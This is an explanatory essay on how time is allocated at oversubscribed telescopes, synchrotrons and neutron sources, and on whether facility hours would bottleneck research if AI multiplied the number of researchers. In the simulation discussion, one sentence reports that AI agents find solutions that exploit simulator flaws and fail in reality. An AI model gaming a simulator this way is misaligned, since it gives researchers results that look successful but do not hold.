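# Oversubscribed scientific facilities and the limit they set on research output

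## What shared facilities are and why their time is scarce

A shared facility is a scientific instrument or site that many outside research groups use, normally by applying for time. Large telescopes, X-ray and neutron sources, particle colliders, cryo-electron microscopes and sequencing centres are all examples, though some fit the definition better than others. At many of them, researchers request far more time than is available. If AI supplied ten times as many researchers next year, but nobody built a new telescope or X-ray station, how much more would researchers discover?

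The US Department of Energy's Office of Science funds many shared facilities that it calls user facilities, which by its definition are open to anyone, regardless of nationality or employer. Reviewers allocate time on the merit of the proposed work. Researchers who intend to publish pay no fee, while a company that keeps its results to itself pays the full cost. Most academic users therefore face no price that would limit demand, so committees of scientists ration the time instead. Some institutes and consortia keep telescopes for their own members, who face little competition (De Becker, 2026, *How to access astronomical observation facilities?*).

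Scientists share these machines mainly because they are expensive. A large telescope costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build and several per cent of that sum each year to run, according to estimates that De Becker cites. A university cannot buy a small part of one, because a storage ring with a gap in it cannot hold a beam and a tenth of a space telescope is useless. Scientists also share machines because expertise has become more specialised. Twenty years ago, a handful of researchers could design an instrument for photographing planets around other stars, take the data on site and interpret the results. Now, as *Limits to research in astrophysics* (2026) describes, some experts in that field know only one subsystem of one key component. It makes sense to gather these specialists around a single machine that other scientists can visit.

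### What the instruments measure

A large telescope gathers light or radio waves from objects too faint for smaller telescopes to detect. Astronomers measure an object's brightness, its position and how its light is spread across wavelengths. From these measurements they work out what it contains, how hot it is and how it moves.

At a synchrotron, electrons circle a storage ring at close to the speed of light and emit intense X-rays where magnets bend their path. The experimental stations around the ring, called beamlines, each have their own instrument and their own applicants. Users put a crystal, a protein or a piece of a battery in the beam. The way the sample scatters or absorbs the X-rays reveals its chemical composition, molecular structure and change over time, according to *Generic Rolling Access to Synchrotron Radiation Facilities* (Dey, Bagschik and colleagues, 2025).

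A neutron source serves a related purpose using neutrons, which it produces in a reactor or by firing protons at a heavy metal target. Neutrons scatter off atomic nuclei, whereas X-rays scatter off electrons, so neutrons can reveal light atoms such as hydrogen that are hard to detect with X-rays. Neutrons are also sensitive to magnetism inside a material.

A collider accelerates two beams of particles and steers them into each other. Detectors around the crossing point record the tracks and energies of the particles that come out. Physicists count how often each kind of event occurs and compare the count with theory.

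A cryo-electron microscope fires electrons through proteins frozen in a thin film of ice. Each image is faint and flat, but software can combine a very large number of them, showing the protein from many angles, into a three-dimensional structure.

A sequencing centre reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA or RNA. Its machines read huge numbers of fragments at once, and software pieces the fragments together or matches them to a known genome.

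These six kinds of facility differ in ways that matter for the argument. An astronomer who wins a night on a telescope chooses where it points. At a collider, large collaborations analyse the same collisions, so adding a physicist doesn't reduce anyone else's beam time. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that sequencing has become several orders of magnitude cheaper. This suggests that the limit it sets on research can change.

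### Counting hours and counting researchers

Different kinds of facility use different units of time. Ground-based astronomers often count nights, Hubble Space Telescope users count orbits, and synchrotron users count shifts, commonly of eight hours. A facility hour is one hour of usable instrument time, whatever the local unit. This excludes a good deal of time, such as hours when cloud blocks the telescope or the beam is down.

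The oversubscription factor is the time that applicants request divided by the time available in one call for proposals. If they request 1,000 hours and the facility has 200, the factor is 5. De Becker defines it this way but warns that usage varies. Some observatories use "oversubscription" only for a count of proposals and call the ratio of hours "pressure", so an undefined figure in a press release may be either.

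The acceptance rate is the share of submitted proposals that receive time. It is not always the inverse of the oversubscription factor, because proposals request different amounts of time. Suppose the 1,000 requested hours come from 40 proposals of 10 hours each and 10 proposals of 60 hours each. With 200 hours available, the oversubscription factor is 5 whichever proposals the committee picks. It could fill the time with 20 short proposals, accepting 40 per cent of the 50 submitted, or with three long and two short ones, accepting 10 per cent.

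If ten times as many researchers apply in the same proportions, requests rise to 10,000 hours and the oversubscription factor rises to 50. The telescope still observes for 200 hours, so it collects data no faster than before. A high oversubscription factor is therefore evidence of demand, but it is not enough to determine how much science the facility would lose or gain if the number of applicants changed.

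New researchers are harder to count than facility hours when the researchers are AIs. An AI researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that does what one full-time human researcher would do. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on what fast AI progress would mean for society, uses much the same measure. It estimates that once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if the trends of the time continued. By that estimate, a tenfold increase is a modest assumption.

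Running time is a poor proxy for this measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. That is not equivalent to 3.1 extra researchers per person, and the error could run in either direction. A person had to step in at least once on more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a human four to eight hours, but agents can do some kinds of coding much faster than people. The company also expects the steps that are hard to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

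Economists call an input a complement when it makes another input more productive and cannot easily be replaced by it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what AI could do, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. It still gains something, because spare pilots let it fly the same planes day and night and choose the best pilot for each mission. Something similar may be true of telescopes and the astronomers who use them.

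### The bottleneck claim

The newest full statement of the worry comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, imagines a world in which AI outdoes people, at lower cost and higher speed, in almost all the scientific work that needs only a computer, and asks what would then hold science back. Part of the answer is physical access: beam time, telescope schedules and laboratory synthesis remain finite however cheap the reasoning gets. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, likewise expect cheap hypotheses to shift the backlog to the laboratory bench unless institutions change. In its strong form, applied to shared facilities, the argument has three premises:

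1. Nobody can add many facility hours in the short run.
2. Discovery in these fields requires new facility hours.
3. Extra researchers cannot substitute for those hours.

If all three premises are true, the tenfold increase in researchers adds almost nothing to research output in these fields. If any one is false, some of the extra effort will increase research output, perhaps by speeding up construction, finding things in existing data, or getting more out of each hour of facility time. The premises can also be partly true, and one that holds firmly for a collider may be only half true for a microscope, so each needs to be tested at each facility.

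The claim applies only to fields that depend on facilities, not to all of science. DeBardeleben contrasts these fields with mathematics, where a computer can hold the problem, the candidate proof and the decisive check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that it had given about 4,000 open problems, and the work required no instrument time. Forethought goes further and argues that the slowest fields do not set the overall pace. Even with no progress in high-energy physics, it argues, a century of technological development could fit into a decade if enough other fields sped up. That may well be right, but it does not help the slow fields themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) uses a formal model in which telescopes and accelerators are inputs that AI does not replace, and concludes that progress in such fields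 may speed up only modestly even with superintelligence.

The premise about supply looks the safest of the three, at least over a single year. In July, more than two months before proposals were due, STScI (2026), the institute that operates the James Webb Space Telescope, announced that it expected to award 7,700 hours in the next cycle. Requests then came to 138,460 hours, 18 times that number, according to STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity* news page. Higher demand could not put a second Webb in orbit by the following summer. Over longer periods the premise weakens. Amodei accepts that intelligence would at first run into hard limits, but expects it to find ways around many of them later, for instance by helping to build a bigger accelerator. Forethought adds that a glut of cheap research labour would make new equipment a much better investment, which should attract funding.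 How long "the short run" lasts therefore matters a great deal, and it will be far shorter for a microscope that a university can order from a manufacturer than for a collider.

Whether discovery needs new hours is more contentious, and the evidence differs by field. Particle physics offers the best case that it does. Amodei observes that its theorists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and that it is not clear being superintelligent would help them much. DeBardeleben makes the general point that no model has access to a measurement that nobody has made. But parts of astrophysics seem to have the opposite problem. *Limits to research in astrophysics* describes data so precise that the physical models are often not ready to fit them, archives that keep growing, and discoveries that researchers struggle to keep up with. A field like that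 needs more thinking, and most of the data are free. De Becker notes that observatories typically reserve new data for about a year for the team that requested them, and then open them to everyone.

Tomašev and colleagues object to relying on old data because records of what happened under past conditions establish correlations but cannot by themselves identify causes. To identify causes, someone has to intervene and see what changes. This objection is strong at a beamline, where the user can heat or squeeze the sample. It is much weaker at a telescope, since an astronomer with new observing time cannot intervene on a star either. The astronomical archive instead lacks the patches of sky, wavelengths and moments that nobody observed. Some of these, such as the first hours of a particular stellar explosion, can never be observed again.

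Simulation could also replace new facility hours. Forethought expects it to substitute for physical experiments in some fields, including materials science and biochemistry. Tomašev and colleagues would use simulations to filter ideas before experiments but not to replace them, partly because AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a flaw in the simulator and fail in reality.

One of DeBardeleben's examples of scarcity can also be read as evidence against the remaining premise, that researchers cannot substitute for facility hours. In the example, AI agents searching for a material that survives an extreme environment generate ten thousand candidate compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme chooses six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Ten times as many agents would produce a hundred thousand candidates and still only two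 measurements. But those two would have been selected from thousands of others, and if the simulations are any good, each is much more likely to work than a composition that a team picked from a list of twenty. DeBardeleben acknowledges that a validated simulation that rules out weak candidates raises the value of the remaining facility time.

Forethought argues that if experiments are the constraint, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour on designing the most useful ones and analysing every result in detail. The argument is sound only if today's experiments leave a lot of room for improvement. All that work could greatly improve what each hour of facility time produces if much of that time is now wasted, but it may help only a little if committees already turn away many proposals nearly as good as the ones they accept and observers already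 plan their nights well.

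## How telescope time is awarded and how far demand exceeds it

Most large observatories choose among proposals in much the same way. The Webb telescope is the example here because the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) publishes figures for almost every step of the process. Webb's Cycle 5 observing year began on 1 July 2026, eleven months after the call for proposals.

### One cycle of the Webb telescope

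STScI released the call on 1 August 2025 and gave astronomers until 15 October to respond. Each team submitted a scientific case and a detailed plan of its targets and instrument settings. The hours a team requests include overheads, such as the time the telescope takes to turn towards its target, so they exceed the hours spent collecting light.

STScI then checked that the proposals complied with its rules. Its slides on the results, *JWST Cycle 5* (2026), report that astronomers submitted 2,942 proposals and later withdrew 12. STScI disqualified another 75, mostly because the team had altered the template, exceeded the page limit or revealed its identity, which reviewers are not supposed to know. Of the remaining 2,855 proposals, 2,568 requested ordinary observing time, for a total of 99,782 hours. Most of the others proposed work on archived data or theory, which needs no telescope time.

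About 550 scientists reviewed the proposals for JWST Cycle 5. The size of a request largely determined who read it (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*). For requests of up to 20 hours, reviewers graded proposals separately, without meeting, and STScI ranked the proposals from those grades. Requests of 20 to 130 hours mostly went to 18 discussion panels, whose members graded all their proposals in advance, then met online for four days to discuss and regrade only the top 30 to 35 per cent. Two executive committees, one for our galaxy and one for everything beyond it, met in person to consider the largest requests.

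Each panel started with a share of the available time proportional to the time its applicants had requested. If proposals about distant galaxies made up a quarter of the requested time, the panel that judged them started with a quarter of the available time. Under this rule, STScI does not have to decide whether galaxies matter more than planets. Astronomers can also increase their field's share by requesting more time, and every panel starts with the same oversubscription factor, regardless of the quality of its proposals.

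STScI asked each panel to rank its best proposals carefully until they added up to twice the time it had been allotted. The surplus gives the panel replacements if it rejects a proposal, for example because another team has proposed nearly the same science. Across the whole telescope, twice the allotment is about 16,000 hours. Reviewers had graded the proposals for the other 84,000 or so hours requested, but the panels did not have to rank them carefully.

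The committees recommend proposals to STScI's director, who makes the decision. The director received their lists on 5 March 2026, and the institute announced the results eight days later. It awarded 8,009 hours, about 1 in 12.5 of those requested. It accepted 254 proposals, about 1 in 11.2 of all those submitted and 1 in 11.4 of those that requested telescope time.

The odds of acceptance varied with the size of the request. STScI accepted 1 in 9.6 proposals for up to 20 hours and 1 in 14.2 of those for 20 to 50 hours. The 105 shortest programmes used 14 per cent of the awarded time, while the 10 longest, each over 130 hours, used 18 per cent.

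Staff then checked that each accepted observation was technically feasible and did not needlessly repeat an earlier one, and began fitting the programmes into a schedule. Some observations fall outside their own cycle, because Webb can observe a given target only at certain times of year. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz expected observations left over from earlier cycles to take about 20 per cent of the time in the Cycle 5 year, and some Cycle 5 observations to take place after that year ended.

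Accepted projects can be less certain to get data from ground-based telescopes than from Webb. De Becker describes observatories that give accepted projects a priority of A, B or C. Astronomers with an A project almost certainly get their data. A C project is often a filler that staff run when a gap opens in the schedule, and its team may get no data.

### Why the first announcement gave 13 to 1

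STScI's *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025) gave the Cycle 5 oversubscription factor as 13 to 1, not 12.5. STScI published it four weeks after the deadline, when it could only compare the 101,751 hours requested with the 8,000 on offer, a ratio of 12.7 that it rounded up. By March it had removed disqualified and withdrawn proposals from the total and could divide by the hours awarded. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz also give a rounded figure of "around 1:12". The differences are small here, but anyone comparing cycles or telescopes should check that the ratios come from the same stage of the process.

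### How Webb's factor doubled in two years

Astronomers submitted 1,173 proposals for Webb's first cycle, according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*, and the number has risen in every cycle since. The table gives the later counts that STScI announced soon after each deadline. The counts for Cycles 3 and 4 come from STScI's *JWST Observers Set World Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2023) and *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024). Neither announcement gives the hours on offer, so the table shows the range of hours implied by the rounded oversubscription factor.

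| Cycle and year of deadline | Proposals | Hours requested | Hours on offer | Oversubscription factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 3, 2023 | 1,931 | about 48,800 | 5,000–6,000 (implied) | about 9 |
| Cycle 4, 2024 | 2,377 | about 78,000 | 8,000–9,000 (implied) | about 9 |
| Cycle 5, 2025 | 2,935 | 101,751 | 8,000 | 13 |
| Cycle 6, 2026 | 3,639 | 138,460 | 7,700 | 18 |

Between Cycles 3 and 4 the requested hours rose by 60 per cent, but the oversubscription factor stayed at about 9 because the hours on offer grew by about as much. They cannot grow that much again, because a year has only 8,760 hours and STScI now awards most of them. Since Cycle 4, every increase in requests has raised the factor.

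STScI offered slightly fewer hours in Cycle 6, 7,700 instead of 8,000, because it wanted fewer programmes to run beyond their own cycle. This does not mean that the telescope will observe less. According to STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates*, a larger pool of accepted programmes makes it easier to keep the telescope busy, while a smaller pool lets teams finish on time. The cut accounts for little of the rise in the oversubscription factor from 13 to 18, since the factor would still have been 17.3 with 8,000 hours on offer.

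Cycle 6 has no acceptance rate yet. The committees will meet in the first eleven days of February 2027, and applicants will hear in the second half of March (STScI, 2026). A rough forecast is possible because the number of accepted proposals has changed little between cycles. In *An update to 'Allocating time on scientific platforms in outer space'*, Williams (2026) analysed accepted observing programmes from all five completed selections. His samples contain 265, 242, 216, 243 and 242 programmes, in order of cycle. Submissions grew 2.5-fold over the same period. If STScI again accepts about 250 proposals of all types, roughly 1 in 15 will succeed.

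The hours requested on Webb more than doubled between Cycle 3 and Cycle 5, and an increase in the number of applicants explains only a small part of that growth. STScI counted 6,008 individual investigators on the Cycle 3 proposals and 7,509 on those for Cycle 5, a rise of 25 per cent. Astronomers also put their names to more proposals, and the average observing proposal grew from 28 hours to 39. Some of this growth probably reflects the larger number of hours on offer, and some may reflect the use of AI to write proposals. Because demand for a telescope can double with only a modest increase in the number of applicants, the assumption that ten times as many researchers would request ten times as many hours could be wrong by a wide margin.

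### Demand at other telescopes

Few telescopes are as oversubscribed as Webb. De Becker collects oversubscription factors from many observatories, some of them decades old, and all the factors are above 1. The range is 6 to 12 for the Hubble Space Telescope and 4 to 6 for Chandra, an X-ray telescope in orbit. Most of the large optical telescopes on the ground fall between 1.5 and 5.

ALMA, an array of radio dishes in Chile, is among the most heavily requested instruments on the ground. Astronomers submitted 1,843 proposals for Cycle 13 and requested more than 37,000 hours on its main array of 12-metre dishes, according to *Record Number of Proposals Submitted for ALMA Cycle 13* (2026) from the European Southern Observatory (ESO), an ALMA partner. Both figures were records, but ALMA had already received 1,838 proposals for Cycle 6. The requests have grown larger since then, much as at Webb.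 ESO's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026) puts the European oversubscription factor at 10.2, also a record. That figure covers only Europe's share of the time, and the factor for the whole array may differ.

The apparently even sharper rise in demand for ESO's own telescopes, also in Chile, could be due entirely to a longer observing period. ESO (2025) received 1,285 valid proposals for its Period 117, about 40 per cent more than in previous periods, and reported that the requested hours had roughly doubled. Period 117 runs for a full year, from May 2026 to April 2027, while earlier periods lasted six months, and ESO has since moved to a single call each year. A period twice as long has about twice as many nights, so a doubling of requested hours leaves the oversubscription factor about the same.

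The number of proposals ESO received per year fell. It received 1,285, whereas two calls at the old rate would have brought in about 1,840. The average request was also about 40 per cent larger than before. One likely reason is that a team whose targets are spread around the sky now needs only one application, instead of one for each half of the year. Another is that a rejected team can no longer reapply six months later and be counted twice in the same year.

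ESO's Very Large Telescope consists of four large telescopes. The most oversubscribed, Yepun, drew requests for 8,402 hours. A year of nights at about nine hours each comes to roughly 3,300 hours, so the requests would be about 2.6 times the available time, or somewhat more after subtracting bad weather and time that ESO has reserved for other uses. De Becker gives a range of 2 to 5 for the Very Large Telescope.

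Some telescopes are barely oversubscribed. NOIRLab, the US national centre for ground-based optical astronomy, handles applications for many telescopes. Its *Proposal Statistics by Telescope* (2026) lists the requests and awards for the first half of 2026, and the table shows seven of the telescopes.

| Telescope | Nights requested | Nights allocated to new requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerro Tololo 1.5-metre | 11.00 | 11.00 | 1.00 |
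| WIYN | 58.26 | 48.18 | 1.21 |
| CHARA | 74.10 | 47.00 | 1.58 |
| Blanco | 60.05 | 28.65 | 2.10 |
| Gemini South | 118.85 | 54.41 | 2.18 |
| Gemini North | 187.62 | 47.89 | 3.92 |
| SOAR | 56.11 | 6.06 | 9.26 |

NOIRLab calculates its oversubscription ratio by dividing the nights requested by the nights it allocated, rather than by the nights available. A ratio of 1.00 therefore means that applicants got all the time they asked for, and the telescope may have had nights left over. At WIYN, a 3.5-metre telescope in Arizona, applicants got five of every six nights they requested.

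Astronomers requested almost the same amount of time on WIYN and SOAR, 58 nights and 56, but the ratio of nights requested to nights available was 1.21 at WIYN and 9.26 at SOAR. The ratios differ because NOIRLab had about 48 nights to give to new requests at WIYN and only six at SOAR. These figures cover only the proposals that went through NOIRLab's committee, so they do not show how busy SOAR was overall. A high ratio can mean that a telescope is unusually popular or that one group of applicants has access to very little of its time.

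The claim that facility hours are a fixed bottleneck is much truer of some telescopes than of others. Extra astronomers could probably find room at some of the smaller ones, at least at first, but most of them could not do there what they want to do with Webb. A small telescope on the ground cannot detect the faintest galaxies, however many nights it has free.

### What the factor does not measure

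A rejected Webb proposal usually leaves the system, and its team must submit it again if they still want the time. The factor of 12.5 therefore doesn't describe a waiting list, although the 99,782 hours requested in Cycle 5 would have kept the telescope busy for more than 12 years. The call for Cycle 6 opened four months after the Cycle 5 results, and De Becker notes that teams often return with a proposal improved using the reviewers' comments. So some unknown share of the 138,460 hours requested in Cycle 6 is Cycle 5 demand counted again. Accepted work does carry over, and ten Cycle 5 programmes, for instance, also won time in later cycles, including 138 hours in Cycle 6.

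Excess demand at a telescope is easy to misjudge. Most applicants to Webb get a rejection within about five months, not a place in a 12-year queue. They may then try again, apply to a different telescope, use archived data or drop the idea. The oversubscription factor is the same whichever they do, although the loss to science differs greatly.

Requests also depend on what astronomers think they can get. Writing a proposal takes a lot of work, so poor odds should discourage some people from applying, and the oversubscription factor then understates how much telescope time astronomers want. Poor odds can also increase requests, if teams submit several proposals in the hope that one succeeds. The Webb figures do not separate the two effects, but requests kept rising as the odds got worse, so discouragement has not been strong enough to stop the growth.

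Very long programmes are the clearest case of demand that the oversubscription factor misses. Webb's committees do not normally approve more than about 300 hours for one programme, so astronomers have little reason to ask for more. In October 2026 STScI invited them to describe projects that would need more than that. Cowing (2026) reports in *Call For White Papers On Multi-Cycle Treasury Concepts With JWST* that the institute will use the answers to decide whether to open a competition for such programmes. The institute also invited objections, understandably, since a single 1,000-hour programme would use 13 per cent of the time Webb offers in a year. If STScI opens the competition, the factor may rise simply because astronomers can ask for time they already wanted.

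Offering more telescope time may also attract more requests. When the hours available on Webb rose by more than half between Cycles 3 and 4, requests rose by a similar proportion. ESO's requests doubled when it began offering twice as many nights in a single call, although much of that increase came from combining two calls into one. This evidence is weak, because demand for Webb was already growing and continued to grow after the supply levelled off. But it suggests that a second Webb would not necessarily halve the oversubscription factor.

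De Becker writes that observatories "love high oversubscription", because funders take it as a sign that a telescope is good and that many scientists depend on it. A high factor helps an observatory argue for money to keep running, upgrade its equipment or add an instrument. This doesn't make the published figures false, but it does mean that an observatory gains from each extra application, even a weak one, at least until it struggles to find enough reviewers. Applicants pay no fee, so an astronomer who would find 40 hours mildly useful can ask for them as easily as one whose whole project depends on them.

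The oversubscription factor doesn't measure the quality of rejected proposals, which is its most serious gap as a guide to how much research is lost. At a factor of 18, Webb turns away seventeen hours for each one it grants, and those hours could be excellent or mediocre. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz write that Cycle 5 had no room for many excellent proposals that reviewers liked. De Becker estimates roughly that only a few per cent of proposals in a typical call are weak, about as many are excellent, and the remaining 80 to 90 per cent are good or very good. He offers this as a rule of thumb for applicants, not a measurement. If it is about right, committees have little trouble finding the weak proposals, and most of their decisions are between good ones that are hard to tell apart.

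## Beam time at X-ray and neutron sources

A synchrotron serves dozens of teams at once, unlike a telescope such as Webb, which points at one patch of sky at a time. Each beamline collects X-rays from its own magnets on the storage ring, and the ring constantly replaces the energy that the electrons lose, so one team's experiment doesn't reduce the X-rays available to another. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble has 46 beamlines around a ring 844 metres in circumference, according to *ESRF celebrates five years of the Extremely Brilliant Source* (2025).

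Neutron sources also supply many instruments at once. Neutrons leave the reactor core or metal target in many directions, and hollow guides carry them to separate instruments. The Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL), also in Grenoble, feeds more than 40 instruments from one reactor. The reactor ran for only 126 days in 2025, but visiting scientists carried out 1,393 experiments, according to ILL's *2025 operations* (2025).

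A free-electron laser is more like a telescope, in that only a few experiments can run at once. Its accelerator sends each bunch of electrons once through a long row of magnets, where the bunch emits a very short, intense flash of X-rays. The electrons do not recirculate, so they cannot supply another team. Some of these facilities also issue calls for proposals on particular subjects. European XFEL, near Hamburg, issued its second call for research on water in 2024.

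Beamlines are built for different experiments, so time on one often cannot replace time on another. A chemist who needs to watch a catalyst under gas cannot use a free shift on a beamline built for protein crystals. ESRF's *Status of the beamlines for the 10th September 2026 deadline* lists at most 189 shifts on any one beamline between March and July 2027. An accepted ESRF proposal received about 14 shifts on average in 2023, so a beamline has room for roughly 13 teams in those five months. National research groups run some of the beamlines and keep two-thirds of the time on those beamlines for themselves.

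### Ways to get beam time

Most academic users submit a standard proposal, which the ESRF accepts twice a year. ESRF's *Proposal Types & Deadlines* lists 10 September 2026 as the deadline for beam time between March and July 2027, so successful teams wait six to eleven months from the deadline to the experiment. A separate call each January covers projects of up to three years, which must also benefit other users.

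Researchers with many samples often apply as a block allocation group, which submits one application for many projects, frequently from several laboratories, and divides the time among them. This suits protein crystallography, where measurements are quick but researchers can't predict months ahead which crystals will grow well. Some facilities push users to combine their projects. HZB, a research centre in Berlin, allows each group only one crystallography proposal, which can contain up to 20 projects. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) asks groups with several projects at its Hamburg beamlines to combine them even if no other group joins in. Counts of proposals can therefore greatly understate the number of projects at these beamlines.

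Rapid access is for people who cannot wait for the next call for proposals. At the ESRF it is open only to structural biologists outside the block allocation groups, who can apply at any time and get beam time six to eight weeks later. Dey and colleagues want to extend this kind of access to every technique. They work at DESY in Hamburg, where users of the PETRA III synchrotron wait about nine months on average. They are testing continuous applications on five beamlines and expect the average wait to fall to about two months. The change adds no shifts, but a team can revise a rejected proposal immediately.

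Companies that pay for beam time can get it sooner. In the DESY trial, they skip the scientific review and go to the top of the schedule, and on some beamlines they can start within two weeks. This business is usually small. In a Chinese-language news report, Li (2026) puts industry's share of income at about 5 per cent at the ILL, including sales of medical isotopes, and about 7 per cent at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. However, one of the ESRF's structural biology beamlines will be open only to commercial users from March to July 2027.

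### Demand by beamline

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, publishes the share of requested shifts that it granted on each beamline. For January to July 2026, ALS granted 51 per cent overall, an oversubscription factor of about 2. The share ranged from 23 to 94 per cent across beamlines. The table shows six of the 23 entries, with their cutoff scores. Lower scores are better, and proposals that scored above the cutoff got no time.

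| ALS beamline | Technique | Share of requested shifts granted | Cutoff score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | Infrared | 94% | 2.32 |
| 12.2.1 | Small-molecule crystallography | 83% | 1.77 |
| 8.3.2 | Tomography | 71% | 1.99 |
| 7.3.3 | Small-angle scattering | 42% | 1.53 |
| 9.3.2 | Photoelectron spectroscopy in gas | 27% | 1.36 |
| 10.0.1 | High-resolution electron spectroscopy | 23% | 1.74 |

A proposal scoring 1.6 would have won time for tomography but not for small-angle scattering. If reviewers apply the same standard on every beamline, ALS turned down better work on some beamlines than it accepted on others, and it could not fix this by moving shifts between them. ALS granted the smallest share of requested shifts on beamline 10.0.1, but that beamline was not the hardest to get into. ALS accepted proposals there with scores up to 1.74, so many of the requests it turned down were probably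 weaker.

The variation is just as wide at MAX IV, a synchrotron in Lund, Sweden, which accepted 230 of 454 proposals in its autumn 2025 call. MAX IV's *Results from the Fall25 call for proposals* gives oversubscription ratios based on proposals instead of hours. They range from 1.07 at BioMAX, a protein crystallography beamline, to 4.10 at CoSAXS, a small-angle scattering beamline.

The ESRF granted 14,223 of the 27,456 shifts requested for 2023, or 52 per cent, according to the 2023 edition of its *User Operation*. Structural biologists received 83 per cent of the shifts they requested, while environmental scientists received 32 per cent. More structural biologists could therefore probably get some beam time, but an additional environmental scientist would mostly take it from another.

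At the neutron centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), oversubscription factors across nine calls for proposals ranged from 1.0 to 3.8, depending on the instrument. In one call, researchers submitted 75 proposals for small-angle neutron scattering, and NIST approved 47. In another, they submitted 146, but NIST approved only 48, and the average experiment was slightly shorter.

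### Why the factor is near 2

The ESRF's overall oversubscription factor, the number of shifts requested divided by the number granted, has stayed close to 2 for two decades. The 2004 edition of ESRF's *User Operation* gives 2.1, and the later figures come from ESRF (2017), *Highlights 2022* and the 2023 edition.

| Year of beam time | Shifts requested | Shifts granted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
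| 2004 | 26,251 | 12,425 | 2.1 |
| 2017 | 34,268 | 14,752 | 2.3 |
| 2022 | 27,762 | 14,549 | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 27,456 | 14,223 | 1.9 |

The ESRF was less oversubscribed than Webb because it had more time available, even though its applicants requested more than twice as many hours. They requested about 220,000 hours for 2023, and about 114,000 were available across all beamlines. Astronomers requested 99,782 hours on Webb in Cycle 5, when 8,009 were available, which gives an oversubscription factor of 12.5. If the ESRF had granted only as many hours as Webb, its factor would have been 27.

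Demand for beam time is also spread across many beamlines. The ESRF received 1,951 applications for 2023, or about 42 per beamline, while 2,568 proposals competed for observing time on the Webb space telescope. Rejected synchrotron users have more alternatives, too. Dey and colleagues count about 30 large synchrotrons worldwide, many of which offer similar techniques, but there is only one Webb. By this reasoning, beam time is less scarce than time on Webb, at least for common techniques.

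But applicants also limit how much time they request. An average ESRF award of 14 shifts is nearly five days of round-the-clock work, and the team needs enough samples ready to fill it. A laboratory that can make only enough samples for one visit has little reason to request three. An astronomer can request 40 hours on Webb without preparing any samples. Careless requests can also count against a team later, because ESRF reviewers see how much beam time the team has had and whether it has submitted its reports, according to ESRF's *Next proposal submission deadline 2027 I*.

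Applicants seem to respond to supply as well. ESRF proposals rose from 792 in 1995 to 2,200 in 2024, according to *30 years of ESRF users* (2024), while the number of beamlines grew about threefold from the 15 that opened in 1994. The ESRF presumably built some of those beamlines to meet demand, so the cause could run either way. Requests can also fall because supply has fallen. CERIC-ERIC's *24th Call for Proposals now closed* (2026) reports a drop in demand after the consortium's Italian partner reduced its beam time to save energy and then closed beamlines for an upgrade. Scientists may have needed those beamlines as much as before, since people don't apply for time on beamlines that are closed.

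The low oversubscription factor therefore probably reflects both abundant beam time and applicants' restraint in requesting it, and the published figures do not show how much each contributes. Restraint matters more for the claim that beam time is a bottleneck, because a laboratory that now requests 14 shifts might request many more if AI made it quicker to choose samples and analyse results. But requests are unlikely to grow as fast as the number of researchers unless sample preparation also gets faster.

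### What a brighter beam adds

Facilities can make more measurements in the same number of shifts by using a more intense beam. A measurement needs a certain number of scattered X-rays before the signal stands out from the noise. If 27 times as many X-rays arrive each second, an exposure that took an hour takes a little over two minutes, provided that the sample survives and the detector keeps up.

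The ESRF replaced its whole storage ring with a new one, the Extremely Brilliant Source. After the old ring closed in December 2018, workers spent three months removing 1,720 tons of equipment from it and nine months installing the new machine. The first X-rays arrived in January 2020, and users returned on 25 August 2020, after 20 months without beam. The new ring keeps its electrons in a much narrower beam, so the X-rays are more concentrated. Martinez-Criado (2026) reports in *How EBS changed what science is possible* that X-ray flux increased by 27 to 40 times on four beamlines. A new X-ray microscope at the ESRF can map toxic metals in soil and plants up to 20 times faster than before.

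At the 2017 rate, users lost about 24,600 shifts to the closure. How quickly the new ring could make that up depends on how much of each shift teams spend collecting data. If a team spends half its shift collecting data and the other half changing and aligning samples, making data collection 20 times faster cuts the total time to 52.5 per cent, so each shift becomes only 1.9 times as productive. If every beamline gained that much, the facility would make up the lost work in about 22 months, but some experiments can't be sped up, such as those that follow a battery through a six-hour charge.

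Since the upgrade, users do not seem to have used the extra brightness to get through more proposals. The ESRF accepted 1,022 proposals in 2017 and 988 in 2023, granting an average of 14.4 shifts each in both years. Some of the 2023 proposals bundled several projects, so the number of separate studies may have risen. But if teams had mainly used the faster beam to finish the same experiments sooner, the average number of shifts should have fallen sharply. According to one of Martinez-Criado's slides, the upgrade "did not make experiments better. It made new experiments possible." For example, the ESRF can now scan whole human organs in fine detail, which nobody could do before.

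The earlier phase of the upgrade is a partial exception. In 2017 the ESRF said that faster beamlines had helped it fit more experiments into a similar number of shifts. With the shutdown approaching, it also had fewer long-term projects that year, which freed time for standard proposals.

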